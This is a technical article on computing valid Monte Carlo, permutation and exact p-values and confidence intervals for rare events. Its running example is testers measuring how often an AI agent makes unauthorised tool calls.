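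With 100 draws, the add-one p-value can't be less than 1/101, so a test at the 0.1% level never raises an alarm. A test that strict requires more draws.

The marmoset paper uses an add-one correction "to avoid zero-valued estimates", but not every nonzero figure is a valid p-value. If the engineer reported 1/(2m) whenever b was zero, 999 draws would give a p-value of about 0.0005. An unchanged system would produce that result once in 1,000 checks, about twice as often as a valid p-value allows. When b is zero, the add-one figure is the smallest valid p-value because it equals the chance that an unchanged system's output ranks ahead of every baseline draw.

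### Small errors across many tests

The add-one rule removes the 30 or so false discoveries in Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Each of those 30 or so genes gets a p-value of 1/1,001 instead of zero. The usual correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies this by 30,000, which gives about 30. Since a probability can't be more than 1, the corrected p-value is 1 and none of the genes counts as a discovery.

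A gene with a real effect couldn't pass either. To reach 5% after the correction, it would need a p-value of no more than 1 in 600,000, which takes at least 599,999 shuffles. A company that ran the engineer's check separately on 30,000 prompts would have the same problem.

P-values above zero can also cause false discoveries if they are slightly too small. Phipson and Smyth consider 50,000 tests in which each p-value is too small by 1/50,000. The Bonferroni threshold for an overall 5% error rate is one in a million, so this error is 20 times the threshold. A test now passes if its correct p-value is below 21 in a million, which happens by chance in about one test in 50,000. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 65% instead of the intended 5%.

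### The dispute over bias

Phipson and Smyth trace the add-one rule to the beginnings of this kind of testing, long before the software that omitted it. Fisher described permutation tests in 1935 and assumed that the researcher would try every shuffle. Dwass examined using a random subset of shuffles in 1957. Barnard seems to have been the first to suggest Monte Carlo tests, in a published comment on another statistician's paper in 1963. All three gave exact formulas for the p-value, but these were not practical to compute at the time, and later writers largely forgot the results on random shuffles.

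Phipson and Smyth blame the later confusion partly on the success of the bootstrap and related methods, which estimate a distribution by resampling the data. These methods encouraged statisticians to think of a p-value as one more quantity to estimate. Davison and Hinkley's textbook *Bootstrap Methods and Their Application* (1997) gives the add-one formula, while Efron and Tibshirani's 1993 textbook on the bootstrap recommends estimating the p-value.

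Geneticists argued about the same point in a journal's letters pages. In *A Note on the Calculation of Empirical P Values from Monte Carlo Procedures*, North, Curtis and Sham (2002) wrote that simulated p-values had become common in their field because many test statistics have no standard distribution, or have one that is unreliable at realistic sample sizes. They recommended (r+1)/(n+1), where r is the number of exceedances in n simulations, and called it an unbiased estimate.

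Critics objected that the add-one estimate is biased, meaning that its average over repeated samples differs from the true value. If we hold the observed output fixed and repeat the baseline draws, b/m averages exactly q, the true tail probability. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be*, a blog post on permutation tests, gives the average of the add-one estimate, which is (1 + mq)/(m + 1) in the notation used here. With 999 draws and q = 0.001, this is about 0.002, twice the true value. With q = 0.5, it is 0.5005, and the bias hardly matters.

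In a second letter with the same title, North, Curtis and Sham (2003) conceded that they had used the wrong term, but said they had mentioned the slight bias in their original letter. They had meant that the formula is valid because it gives the correct *type 1 error* rate, or rate of false alarms.

The critics also argued, correctly, that estimating a p-value and controlling the error rate are separate questions, and that an estimate of zero doesn't imply an error rate of zero because the researcher sets that rate in advance. But b/m still isn't a valid p-value, because comparing it with a strict preset error rate produces too many false alarms.

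An unbiased estimate of q fails here because it can still fall below the threshold when q is above it. When the threshold is close to zero, this happens more often than the opposite error. Phipson and Smyth describe the upward bias of the add-one figure as just large enough to allow for this uncertainty. Limiting false alarms therefore requires the add-one figure, although b/m with a confidence interval is suitable for reporting how extreme one particular output is.

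### Whether the observed output belongs in the count

Another objection, which Brainder attributes to Pesarin and Salmaso (2010), is that adding 1 to the numerator and denominator puts the observed output into the group it is being compared with. If the null hypothesis is false, the observed score comes from a different distribution and contaminates the baseline scores. If the null hypothesis is true, every shuffle is equally likely, so there is no reason to always include the original arrangement.

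The add-one p-value counts the observed output among the baseline draws. This is valid because a p-value is meant to limit false alarms, which can happen only when the null hypothesis is true, and the observed output is then exchangeable with the baseline draws. If the system has changed, the output doesn't belong with those draws, and including it makes the test slightly less likely to detect the change. The add-one p-value exceeds b/m by at most 1/(m+1), which is 0.001 with 999 draws.

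The observed output is guaranteed a place in the ranking because the engineer already has it. The test ranks it among all 1,000 outputs, and without it there would be only 999. Brainder accepts that researchers can choose whether to force the original arrangement into a random set of shuffles, but treats including it as compulsory in practice.

### A test built from sampled model outputs

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) already applies the rule to language models. It tests whether changing the prompt or switching to another model alters the distribution of outputs. The engineer's problem is similar, but the paper's test uses k outputs from each side, while the engineer compares one output with a baseline.

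The test first converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. It then measures how similar the original outputs are to one another and to the outputs produced after the change. If the change has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. The test score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of the two sets, a measure of how much they differ.

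To see how large this score would be by chance, they pool the 2k outputs, randomly divide them into two new groups of k, and recompute the score. They repeat this B times. Each repetition reuses existing outputs, so it needs no more calls to the model, which are usually the main cost. They shuffle the outputs rather than the similarities because each output contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are correlated and not exchangeable.

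The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and count is the number that score at least as high as the original division. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), never zero, so a p-value below 0.001 requires at least 1,000 shuffles.

(Shuffles of one data set are not independent draws from the null distribution, as the engineer's are. Hemerik and Goeman call Phipson and Smyth's proof incomplete for permutation tests for this reason, and supply the missing conditions. Choosing at random among all possible divisions, as Rauba and colleagues do, meets them.)

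In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, to change the answers little and the other four, which included a comedian and a child, to change them a lot. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles produced a significant change at the 5% level, but five of the eight tests with other roles did. The seven smaller models showed no such pattern, with significant changes in seven of 28 tests for medical roles and six of 28 for the rest.

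Of the 72 tests, 18 were significant. If no role had any effect, about four would be significant by chance, so the experiment seems to have detected real changes. But some of the 18 may well be false positives, and a reader can't tell which ones from the p-values alone.

A non-significant result also provides little evidence about anything the score doesn't measure. Rauba and colleagues warn that their test detects only differences that show up in the similarity scores. The engineer's grader has the same limitation. An update that made the agent ruder but no closer to making an unauthorised call could leave every score unchanged.

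For audits with many prompt changes, Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction and propose sampling more outputs to recover the lost statistical power. The auditor also needs more shuffles. With 100 changes to test and an overall error rate of 5%, a p-value must be at or below 0.0005 to be significant, which is impossible with fewer than 1,999 shuffles, however many outputs the auditor samples.

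## Choosing the number of draws and when to stop

With m baseline draws, an add-one p-value can't be below 1/(m+1), so a test at level a needs at least 1/a − 1 baseline draws. That is 19 for a 5% test, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

The minimum m rises quickly with the number of tests. Suppose the engineer has 200 graders, one for each kind of misbehaviour on the testers' list, and wants to know whether the logged output is unusual on any of them. With a Bonferroni correction and an overall level of 5%, a p-value must be at most 0.05/200, or 1 in 4,000, to be significant, so m must be at least 3,999.

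Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, point out that the total number of draws grows with the square of the number of tests if each test needs its own draws. For 200 tests, the total is 799,800. The engineer needs only 3,999, because all 200 graders can score the same outputs and the Bonferroni correction doesn't require the tests to be independent.

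The minimum of 3,999 draws allows no exceedances, though, because a single one doubles the p-value to 1 in 2,000, which is too high. If the logged output has a tail probability of 1 in 10,000 on one grader, well below the threshold, it would still fail the test about a third of the time. With 39,999 draws, the threshold allows nine exceedances, and the same output would pass 99% of the time.

### Why 99 draws can be better than 100

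The add-one p-value is valid for any m, but a small m lowers the test's *power*, the chance that it detects a real change in the system. Phipson and Smyth say that more draws "should generally provide greater power", but in May 2026, Cha, Lee and colleagues proved in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that there are infinitely many exceptions.

This happens because exceedances come in whole numbers. A test at level a raises an alarm if there are at most floor(a(m+1)) − 1 exceedances in m draws. At the 5% level, this cut-off is zero for every m from 19 to 38, so each draw after the nineteenth lowers the power by adding another chance of an exceedance. At m = 39 the cut-off rises to one and the power jumps. The table shows this for an output with a tail probability of 0.01.

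| Baseline draws, m | Exceedances allowed at 5% | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 83% |
| 38 | 0 | 68% |
| 39 | 1 | 94% |
| 58 | 1 | 89% |
| 59 | 2 | 98% |

Earlier work had found such falls for a single fixed data set. Cha and colleagues show that they remain after averaging over all the data sets the test might be applied to, unless the tail probability is always 1. At the usual levels of 10%, 5% and 1%, the peaks occur exactly where a(m+1) is a whole number. In simulations of four common test statistics, with every m from 1 to 500, the peaks appeared where the theorem predicts.

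This gives a second reason to choose 19, 99 or 999 draws, besides the exact false-alarm rate. The popular round numbers 100 and 1,000 are each one draw past a peak. But the loss is small. One extra draw can reduce the power by at most

√(a/(1 − a)) / √(2π(m+1)).

At the 5% level, the loss from going from 99 draws to 100 is at most 0.9 percentage points, and from 999 to 1,000 it is at most 0.3. These losses add up until the cut-off next rises, which is why the table shows a loss of 15 points between 19 and 38 draws. With 1,000 draws or more, an engineer can mostly ignore the effect.

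Extra draws make the p-value more stable and allow finer distinctions, so Cha and colleagues don't object to them. They recommend choosing the number of draws, m, in advance, as part of the definition of the test.

### How much the p-value changes on a rerun

Two engineers who test the same logged output with the same grader can get different p-values, because each samples new baseline draws. Suppose the output's tail probability is 0.04 and each engineer uses 99 draws. The number of exceedances averages about four, with a standard deviation of nearly two, and about 96% of reruns give a p-value between 0.02 and 0.09. At the 5% level, 64% of reruns raise an alarm, so the two engineers will disagree almost half the time.

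| Baseline draws, m | Standard deviation of the p-value (tail probability 0.04) | Alarms at 5% (tail probability 0.04) | Alarms at 5% (tail probability 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.019 | 64% | 28% |
| 999 | 0.006 | 93% | 8% |
| 9,999 | 0.002 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The last column is close to an example in Stoepker and Castro's (2024) *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, a survey of ways to choose the number of draws. With a tail probability of 0.06 and 1,000 draws, the test is wrongly significant at the 5% level about 7.8% of the time. This is consistent with the proof that the add-one p-value is valid, because the 5% guarantee is an average over all the outputs an unchanged system might produce, and most of those have tail probabilities far above 0.06. For one particular output, the luck of the baseline draws can still decide the result, which Stoepker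 and Castro consider unacceptable in many settings.

Whether the engineer needs more draws depends on how close the p-value is to the threshold. Near a threshold a, the p-value from m draws has a standard deviation of about √(a(1 − a)/m), which is 0.007 for a 5% test with 999 draws. A p-value within about two standard deviations of the threshold, here between 0.036 and 0.064, could easily fall on the other side in a rerun. The engineer's result of 0.001 is far below 0.05, so a 5% test doesn't need more draws. At the 0.1% level, the result is right on the threshold, and a single exceedance in a rerun would put it above.

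An engineer who expects borderline results should plan for 9,999 draws from the start. The add-one rule assumes that the number of draws, m, doesn't depend on the results, so adding draws after seeing a borderline result requires a different kind of p-value.

### Estimating a rate by waiting for hits

The testers might also want to stop early. Instead of sampling a fixed 1,000 outputs, they could sample until the first unauthorised call, at draw L, and report a rate of 1/L. This seems natural but gives a badly inflated figure on average. The chance that the first hit comes at draw L is p(1 − p)^(L−1), so the average of 1/L is

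Σ p(1 − p)^(L−1) / L = p log(1/p) / (1 − p).

If testers stop at the first hit, on draw L, and report 1/L as the rate, their estimate averages 0.0069 when the true rate is 0.001, about seven times too high. Early hits cause most of this error. The first draw is a hit in only one in a thousand attempts, but the testers then report a rate of 100%. The typical error is much smaller because the median L is 693, which gives an estimate of 0.0014.

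The testers can remove the bias by waiting for the h-th hit, with h at least 2, and reporting (h − 1)/(L − 1). The formula leaves out the last draw because it is a hit whatever the rate. The h-th hit comes at draw L with probability C(L−1, h−1) p^h (1 − p)^(L−h). Multiplying this by (h − 1)/(L − 1) gives p times the probability that hit number h − 1 comes at draw L − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all L, so the expected value of the estimate is p.

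If the fifth hit (h = 5) comes at draw L = 4,001, the unbiased estimate (h − 1)/(L − 1) is 4/4,000, or 0.1%, while h/L would give 0.125%. The unbiased formula is useless with h = 1 because it always gives zero. Most testers also have a budget, so they may set a limit of n samples in advance. If they reach that limit with k hits, fewer than h, they can report k/n, and the combined procedure is still unbiased.

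The same adjustment works for the exact upper confidence bound, which is calculated as if there had been h − 1 hits in L − 1 samples. If sampling stops at the first hit and that hit comes at draw 1,000, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.30%, the same as for no hits in 999 samples. If the number of samples was fixed at 1,000 in advance and one was a hit, the bound is 0.47%. A report therefore has to state the stopping rule as well as the counts.

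Sampling until there are h hits fixes the relative precision in advance, even if the testers know nothing about the rate p. When hits are rare, the relative standard error of the unbiased estimate is about 1/√(h − 2), so about 100 hits give 10%, much as they would in a fixed-size sample. But the testers can't know beforehand how many samples they will need, which is h/p on average.

### Besag and Clifford's sequential p-value

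For the engineer's test, Besag and Clifford published a stopping rule in 1991 that is still in use. It saves draws when the observed output is plainly unremarkable:

1. Choose a number of exceedances h and a maximum number of draws m before starting.
2. Sample and score baseline draws one at a time, counting exceedances.
3. If the h-th exceedance comes at draw L, stop and report h/L.
4. If m draws pass with fewer than h exceedances, report the usual (b+1)/(m+1).

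With h = 10 and m = 999, an output whose tail probability is 0.5 will reach ten exceedances after about 20 draws, and the engineer can stop with a p-value near 0.5. If the system is unchanged, the test needs about 56 draws on average instead of 999. The output in the running example had no exceedances, so the engineer would still need all 999 draws and would still report 0.001.

The p-value h/L is valid by the rank argument. The p-value is h/L or less exactly when the first L − 1 draws include at most h − 1 exceedances. The observed output is then among the top h of L outputs, which has probability h/L if nothing has changed. With h = 1, the engineer reports 1/L, which is a valid p-value even though it is a very poor estimate of a rate.

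A smaller h requires fewer draws but bases the decision on less data. With h = 10, a 5% decision depends on only the first 199 draws, because ten exceedances by then already put the p-value above 0.05. With h = 50 and m = 999, the engineer would always reach the same 5% decision as with 999 fixed draws, and would need about 200 draws on average if the system were unchanged.

*CircaFMM* (2026), a method for finding genes whose activity follows a daily cycle, uses this stopping rule but applies the add-one formula to the counts at the stop. The result, (h+1)/(L+1), is slightly larger than h/L and therefore safe.

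### Why the engineer can't just keep looking

Besag and Clifford's rule does not allow sampling to stop early on the grounds that the evidence looks strong. This excludes computing the add-one p-value after every draw and stopping as soon as it reaches 0.05.

Suppose the engineer checks after 19 draws and, if the result isn't significant, checks again after 39. Each check alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the two false alarms don't always happen together, so the chance of at least one is 6.2%. With no limit on the number of draws, that chance rises to about 8.1%.

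This is less serious than the usual problem of peeking at data, because the observed output stays the same and only the baseline grows. The harm is mostly in borderline cases. An output with a tail probability of 0.06 would eventually reach a p-value of 0.05 or less in about 69% of such searches, compared with 8% of tests using a fixed 999 draws.

Starting again with new draws and keeping the best result is also invalid. Three runs of 99 draws each give that same output a 63% chance of at least one significant result. Stoepker and Castro warn about such reruns and suggest that anyone who might want more draws later use a method that allows for them.

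### Tests that allow stopping at any time

An *anytime-valid* p-value stays valid however the engineer decides when to stop, even if the engineer watches every draw.

One way to get such a p-value is to assume the worst case, in which every later draw is an exceedance. Suppose the engineer follows Besag and Clifford's rule with no maximum and has b exceedances after t draws. The h-th exceedance would then come at draw t + h − b, so Fischer and colleagues report h/(t + h − b). With h = 10 and no exceedances, this p-value reaches 0.05 after 190 draws.

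Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, derive a family of these tests from a gambling game. The engineer starts with one dollar and, before each draw, bets on whether it will be an exceedance. The odds are fair if the system is unchanged. In that case, after t − 1 draws with b exceedances, the chance that draw t is another is (b+1)/(t+1), because the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Expected wealth in a fair game stays at one dollar, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore raise an alarm at the 5% level as soon as wealth reaches 20 dollars. More generally, 1 divided by the highest wealth so far is an anytime-valid p-value.

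The boldest strategy is to bet all the money on no exceedance at every draw. The first draw has an even chance of being clean, so a win doubles the money. After one clean draw, the next has a 2/3 chance of being clean, so a win multiplies the money by 3/2. The win after that multiplies it by 4/3. After t clean draws the engineer has t + 1 dollars, so 19 clean draws give 20 dollars, enough for an alarm at the 5% level. The engineer's 999 clean draws would give 1,000 dollars, for a p-value of 0.001. This equals the add-one p-value, and the engineer could have stopped after any draw.

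But a single exceedance reduces the bold strategy's wealth to zero, and it can't recover. An output with a tail probability of 0.01 has a 17% chance of an exceedance in the first 19 draws. Fischer and Ramdas generally prefer a strategy that spreads its bets over tail probabilities from zero to some value c just below the significance level. With c = 0.04, a 5% test needs 39 clean draws, but it can also succeed within 200 draws with as many as five exceedances. With c = 0.049, it needs 77 clean draws. If the true tail probability is below c, the test is certain to raise an alarm eventually, provided the engineer keeps drawing. However, the wealth can never exceed 1/c. With c = 0.04, the p-value can't fall below 0.04 however strong the evidence is, so the test gives very little information beyond a decision at the chosen level.

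Stoepker and Castro want the p-value itself to be reliable for the particular output under test. If an output has a tail probability of 5%, 30 draws will contain no exceedance about 21% of the time, so seeing none in 30 draws is weak evidence that the tail probability is below 5%. Their method computes an upper limit on the tail probability after every draw, keeps the lowest limit so far, and adds a small number ε to it. The chance that the reported figure is ever below the true tail probability is at most ε, for which they suggest 1 in 100,000.

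This stronger guarantee takes many more draws. With no exceedances, the figure falls below 0.05 only after 339 draws, and after the engineer's 999 it would be 0.018 instead of 0.001. Stoepker and Castro also compared methods on an experiment with 20 plants, where they could calculate the true p-value, 0.024, by trying every shuffle. Over 10,000 reruns, Fischer and Ramdas's spread-bet strategy, set to stop when its wealth fell too low, averaged 167 draws and missed the result in 1.7% of reruns, while Stoepker and Castro's method averaged 1,821 draws and missed it in none.

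For a single check like the engineer's, 999 draws fixed in advance are simple and usually good enough. If the company checks every logged output, Besag and Clifford's rule will avoid most of the draws, because most outputs will be unremarkable. The betting methods are most useful when each draw takes a lot of time or compute, such as an agent working for hours on one task, and when the engineer needs only a decision at a significance level chosen beforehand.

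## Comparing the hit counts of two models

Testers often have two samples to compare, rather than the single output and baseline that the engineer had. Suppose the company trains a new version of its agent, and the testers send it the folder-tidying prompt 1,000 times at the same settings as before. They find unauthorised tool calls in 5 outputs, compared with 0 in 1,000 for the old version. They want to know whether the new version really makes such calls more often.

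The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0 to 0.37% for the old version and 0.16% to 1.16% for the new one. The overlap doesn't settle whether the two rates differ, because intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference.

A *permutation test* compares the samples directly. Its null hypothesis is that both versions draw their outputs from the same distribution. If so, the 2,000 outputs are exchangeable, so the testers can repeatedly shuffle the "old" and "new" labels among them and count how often at least five hits are labelled "new".

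With so few hits, they can work this out without shuffling anything. All five hits must get the "new" label. The first gets it with probability 1,000/2,000, which leaves 999 "new" labels among 1,999 for the second, and so on:

(1000/2000) × (999/1999) × (998/1998) × (997/1997) × (996/1996) = 0.031.

If one version has five hits and the other has none, the exact one-sided p-value is a product of five factors, each almost exactly a half. It is therefore about 1/32, the probability of five heads in five coin tosses, whether each version supplied a thousand outputs or a million. With four hits against none, the product has one factor fewer and comes to 0.062, which is not significant at the 5% level.

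| Hits in 1,000 old outputs | Hits needed in 1,000 new outputs (5%, one-sided) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.046 |

If the testers would have reported a decrease just as readily, they should double the p-value. Five against none then gives 0.062, and they need six. (All this assumes independent outputs. If the outputs come in clusters from several prompts, the testers should shuffle whole prompts.)

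### Shuffling labels and drawing fresh outputs

The testers might want to compare the versions' average grader scores instead of their hit counts. There are about 10^600 ways to divide 2,000 outputs into two equal groups, so they would have to use a random sample of shuffles and apply the add-one rule.

The formula is the same as the engineer's, but Hemerik and Goeman insist that the procedure is different. All the shuffles reuse the same 2,000 outputs, and every shuffle of the hit data contains the same five hits. The shuffled data sets are independent only if we treat the pooled outputs as fixed. More shuffles bring the p-value closer to 0.031, the value the data already determine, but only new outputs can add evidence.

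Hemerik and Goeman show that the test is valid if the permitted shuffles form a *group* in the mathematical sense. The set must include the shuffle that leaves every label where it was. Each shuffle must be reversible by a shuffle in the set, and doing any two in a row must have the same effect as one shuffle in the set. The set of all possible shuffles meets these conditions.

Some researchers have instead used "balanced" shuffles, in which each label goes to equal numbers of outputs from both sources. These shuffles don't form a group, and the p-values they give can be too small. Suppose each version produces four outputs, and all four new ones are hits while none of the old ones are. Only one of the 70 ways to divide the eight outputs puts all four hits under "new", so the correct p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. A balanced shuffle always puts two hits under each label, so none of 999 balanced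 shuffles would match the observed result, and the testers would report a p-value of 0.001. But if both versions had a hit rate of one half, this result would occur by chance once in 256 comparisons, which is about four times the reported p-value.

The testers include the identity in the list for the same reason that the engineer counts the observed output. Together with the 999 random shuffles, it makes 1,000 arrangements. If the null hypothesis is true, each arrangement is equally likely to have been the original, because the group conditions ensure that the list has the same distribution whichever one was the original. The real arrangement's score is therefore among the 50 highest at most 5% of the time.

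### When shuffles can repeat

Most software generates each shuffle independently, so it can produce the same one twice or reproduce the original. The add-one p-value is then slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth give the exact value. Let N be the number of distinct arrangements, including the original, and suppose that each gives a different score. If the null hypothesis is true, the original is equally likely to have any rank j from 1 to N, and a random shuffle then matches or beats it with probability j/N. Averaging over the ranks gives

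p = (1/N) Σ F(b; m, j/N), summed over j from 1 to N,

where F(b; m, q) is the chance of at most b exceedances in m draws that each have probability q. When N is too large for the sum, they replace it with an integral:

p ≈ (b+1)/(m+1) − ∫ F(b; m, q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1/(2N).

They illustrate this with a one-sided test on two groups of five, for which N is 252. With 100 random shuffles and no exceedances, the exact p-value is 0.0080, the integral gives 0.0081, and the add-one rule gives 0.0099. The add-one figure is 23% too high, which reduces power somewhat but causes no false alarms. The integral term is at most 1/(2N), so with 1,000 outputs from each version the correction is negligible.

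Phipson and Smyth prefer shuffles that never repeat, because the add-one formula is then exact and the test has more power, but they say this is surprisingly hard to program. For two groups of five, going through all 252 arrangements is easier.

Phipson and Smyth's formula needs distinct scores, and hit-or-miss data have almost none. With five hits among 2,000 outputs, the number under the "new" label can take only six values, from 0 to 5, and these aren't equally likely. *Exact permutation p-values*, the documentation for their software, describes one input as the number of distinct values the test statistic can take, and adds that this generally equals the number of possible permutations. For hit counts, it doesn't. A tester who entered 6, and had 31 exceedances in 999 shuffles, would get a p-value below 10^−40 when the right answer is 0.031. Entering the full number of arrangements gives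 about 0.032, which is safe. Hemerik and Goeman prove that the add-one p-value stays valid with ties, though it is no longer exact.

### Fisher's exact test

There is no need for random shuffles when the data are hits and misses. The calculation that gave 0.031 is a case of *Fisher's exact test*, which adds up the probabilities of every arrangement at least as extreme as the real one. If the new version has x hits in n₁ outputs, the old version supplied n₂ outputs, and the two have s hits between them, then

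p = Σ C(n₁, j) C(n₂, s−j) / C(n₁+n₂, s), summed over j from x to s.

This formula always gives the same answer for the same counts, whereas random shuffles can give different answers. In an example from Cha and colleagues, each group has 15 outputs. With no hits in one group and four in the other, the exact p-value is 0.0498, just under 5%. With 999 random shuffles, the p-value for the same data would fall below 5% only about half the time. In their calculations, the power of the random version stabilises only at around a million shuffles.

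Critics mainly object that Fisher's test is too cautious. It treats the total number of hits as fixed, and when that total is small, few p-values are possible and most are well above 5%. If both models had a true rate of one in 1,000, a 5% one-sided test on 1,000 outputs from each would give a false positive in only 0.14% of comparisons. Defenders reply that fixing the total loses little, because it carries almost no information about which model is worse. They also say that people should report p-values without relying on a fixed threshold. Fay and Hunsberger (2019) review this dispute in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* and find no method that has every desirable property.

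Fay and Hunsberger discuss an alternative, the *mid-p value*, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For four hits against none, this reduces the p-value from 0.062 to 0.031. The mid-p test doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit, though any excess is usually small. They cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and rate, in which the test typically kept to its 5% limit in 90 to 95% of cases.

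Testers can keep the guarantee by using mid-p values only to rank the possible results from least to most extreme. The p-value is then the highest probability, over every rate the two versions might share, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For four hits against none, this is also about 0.03. The p-value depends heavily on the ranking, however. Fay and Hunsberger's simplest recommendation for differences is to rank results by the difference in hit rates and break ties. This is a bad choice for rare hits. Five against none would get a p-value of about 0.4, because the calculation allows for a shared rate of 50%, at which a gap of five hits in 1,000 is not unusual.

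Fisher's test is a sound default because it is valid and easy to check. A tester who wants a more powerful test has to choose it before counting the hits.

### How often the test would notice a difference

Small samples miss even large differences. In Cha and colleagues' example, one group never produces a hit and the other does so 16% of the time, which is hardly rare. With 15 outputs in each group, the exact test needs four hits and finds the difference in only 21% of experiments. With 25 in each, it needs five hits and succeeds 37% of the time. (The larger groups need an extra hit because the chance that all four fall in one group rises from 0.0498 to 0.0549.)

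A thousand outputs from each version works better, but is still too few for rare behaviours. If the old version never makes an unauthorised call and the new one does so in 0.5% of outputs, the testers have a 56% chance of getting the five hits they need. For an 80% chance, the expected number of hits must be about 6.7, which takes about 6.7/p outputs from each version, where p is the new version's rate. At a rate of one in 10,000, the testers need about 67,000 outputs from each version, more than twice the 30,000 that would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit.

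Differences are much harder to detect when both rates are low. If the old version's rate is one in 10,000 and the new version's is one in 1,000, a comparison of 1,000 outputs from each would detect this tenfold increase about once in 300 attempts. The other attempts would find no significant difference.

Extra outputs from the old version can help if the company already has them. Suppose it has 9,000 old outputs with no hits and finds two hits in 1,000 new ones. If both versions had the same hit rate, the chance that both hits would fall among the new outputs would be (1,000/10,000) × (999/9,999), or about 0.01. This is the one-sided p-value, which would be about 0.25 if the samples were equal in size.

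### An interval for the difference or the ratio

The report should give both counts, both sample sizes, and an interval for either the difference between the rates or their ratio, because a p-value of 0.031 doesn't measure how much worse the new version is.

The Wald interval for the difference between the two rates fails as it does for a single rate, because the old version's standard error comes out as zero. *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022) explains one remedy, the Agresti-Caffo interval, which adds one hit and one miss to each group before applying the Wald formula.

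Newcombe's hybrid score interval combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. Its lower end is the observed difference minus √((new rate − its lower limit)² + (old upper limit − old rate)²). Here that is 0.50 − √(0.286² + 0.383²), or 0.02 percentage points. According to *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023), Newcombe reviewed 11 methods in 1998, and his own had good average and minimum coverage.

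Fay and Hunsberger recommend *melded* intervals for quick calculation. The method combines the exact one-sided limits for each rate at all confidence levels into a distribution for the difference between the rates. Nobody has fully proved that the intervals always reach their stated coverage, though extensive calculations support this.

| Method | 95% interval for new rate minus old rate, in percentage points |
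|---|---|
| Wald | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| Agresti-Caffo | −0.02 to 1.02 |
| Newcombe | 0.02 to 1.17 |
| Melded | −0.02 to 1.16 |

The melded interval includes zero, consistent with the two-sided Fisher p-value of 0.062, but Newcombe's interval excludes it. Testers who use Fisher's test should therefore use the melded interval, so that their interval and p-value don't contradict each other. For a one-sided 5% test, the matching 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 1.05 percentage points.

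The ratio is often easier to understand, but its estimate here is five divided by zero. The testers can still find a lower limit. Suppose the new version's rate is r times the old one's. With equal samples and rare hits, each hit comes from the new version with probability r/(r+1), so the probability that all five do is (r/(r+1))^5, which equals 5% when r is 1.22. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the new version makes unauthorised calls at least 1.2 times as often, but they cannot give an upper limit. To claim "at least ten times as often" when the old version has no hits, they would need 32 hits from the new one. R Documentation's *rateratio.test* describes software that uses the same kind of binomial calculation to find exact intervals for a ratio.

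If neither version produces a hit, the data give no information about the ratio of the two rates. Fay and Hunsberger point out that this could easily happen whether the true ratio was 100 or 1/100, as long as both rates were very small, and they set the p-value to 1. The data do still limit the difference between the rates. With 0 hits in 1,000 outputs from each version, the melded 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.37 to 0.37 percentage points.

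## What a small or reused baseline can show

Suppose each run of the agent takes hours, and the engineer has time for only 19 baseline draws. None scores as high as the observed output, so the add-one p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Even if the draws are independent and come from the right source, 19 are too few to show that at most 5% of the tested model's outputs would score that high.

The observed output beat the highest of the 19 draws, but the true share of the model's outputs above that highest draw varies from one set of draws to another. The share is more than 10%, for example, whenever all 19 draws miss the model's top tenth. In general, it is more than t with probability (1 − t)^19, so it follows a *Beta distribution* with parameters 1 and 19, written Beta(1,19). The share averages 1/20, but it is above 5% in 38% of sets of 19 draws and above 10% in 14%.

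The observed output's tail probability can't be larger than this share, so its 95% upper bound is 14.6%, the exact bound for no hits in 19 samples.

### An average over baselines

The p-value of 0.05 is still valid. Suppose the engineer samples 19 new draws for every check and raises an alarm when the observed output exceeds all of them. If the system hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is above 5% for some sets of draws and below 5% for others. This chance follows a Beta(1,19) distribution, whose mean is 5%, so over many checks about 5% give a false alarm.

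*Marginal validity* limits the false-alarm rate averaged over new baselines as well as new observed outputs. *Calibration-conditional validity* is stronger because it limits the rate for the particular baseline the engineer has. No useful method can guarantee this for every baseline, since all the draws in a baseline of 19 might happen to score low. Methods instead guarantee it for a stated share of baselines, such as 90%.

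Researchers in conformal inference, a family of methods for attaching error guarantees to the output of any predictive model, call the baseline a calibration set and the add-one p-value a conformal p-value. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the marginal guarantee as controlling only the mean of a Beta distribution, whose tail determines how often an unfavourable baseline occurs.

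The rule for any number of draws, m, goes back to Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state that if scores are continuous, the true false-alarm rate of a test at level a follows Beta(l, m+1−l), where l is a(m+1) rounded down. When a(m+1) is a whole number, the mean is a and the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)/(m+2)).

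| Baseline draws, m | Level of the test | Standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate | Rate exceeded by one baseline in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 4.8 points | 14.6% |
| 99 | 5% | 2.2 points | 9.0% |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 points | 6.2% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.3 points | 1.6% |
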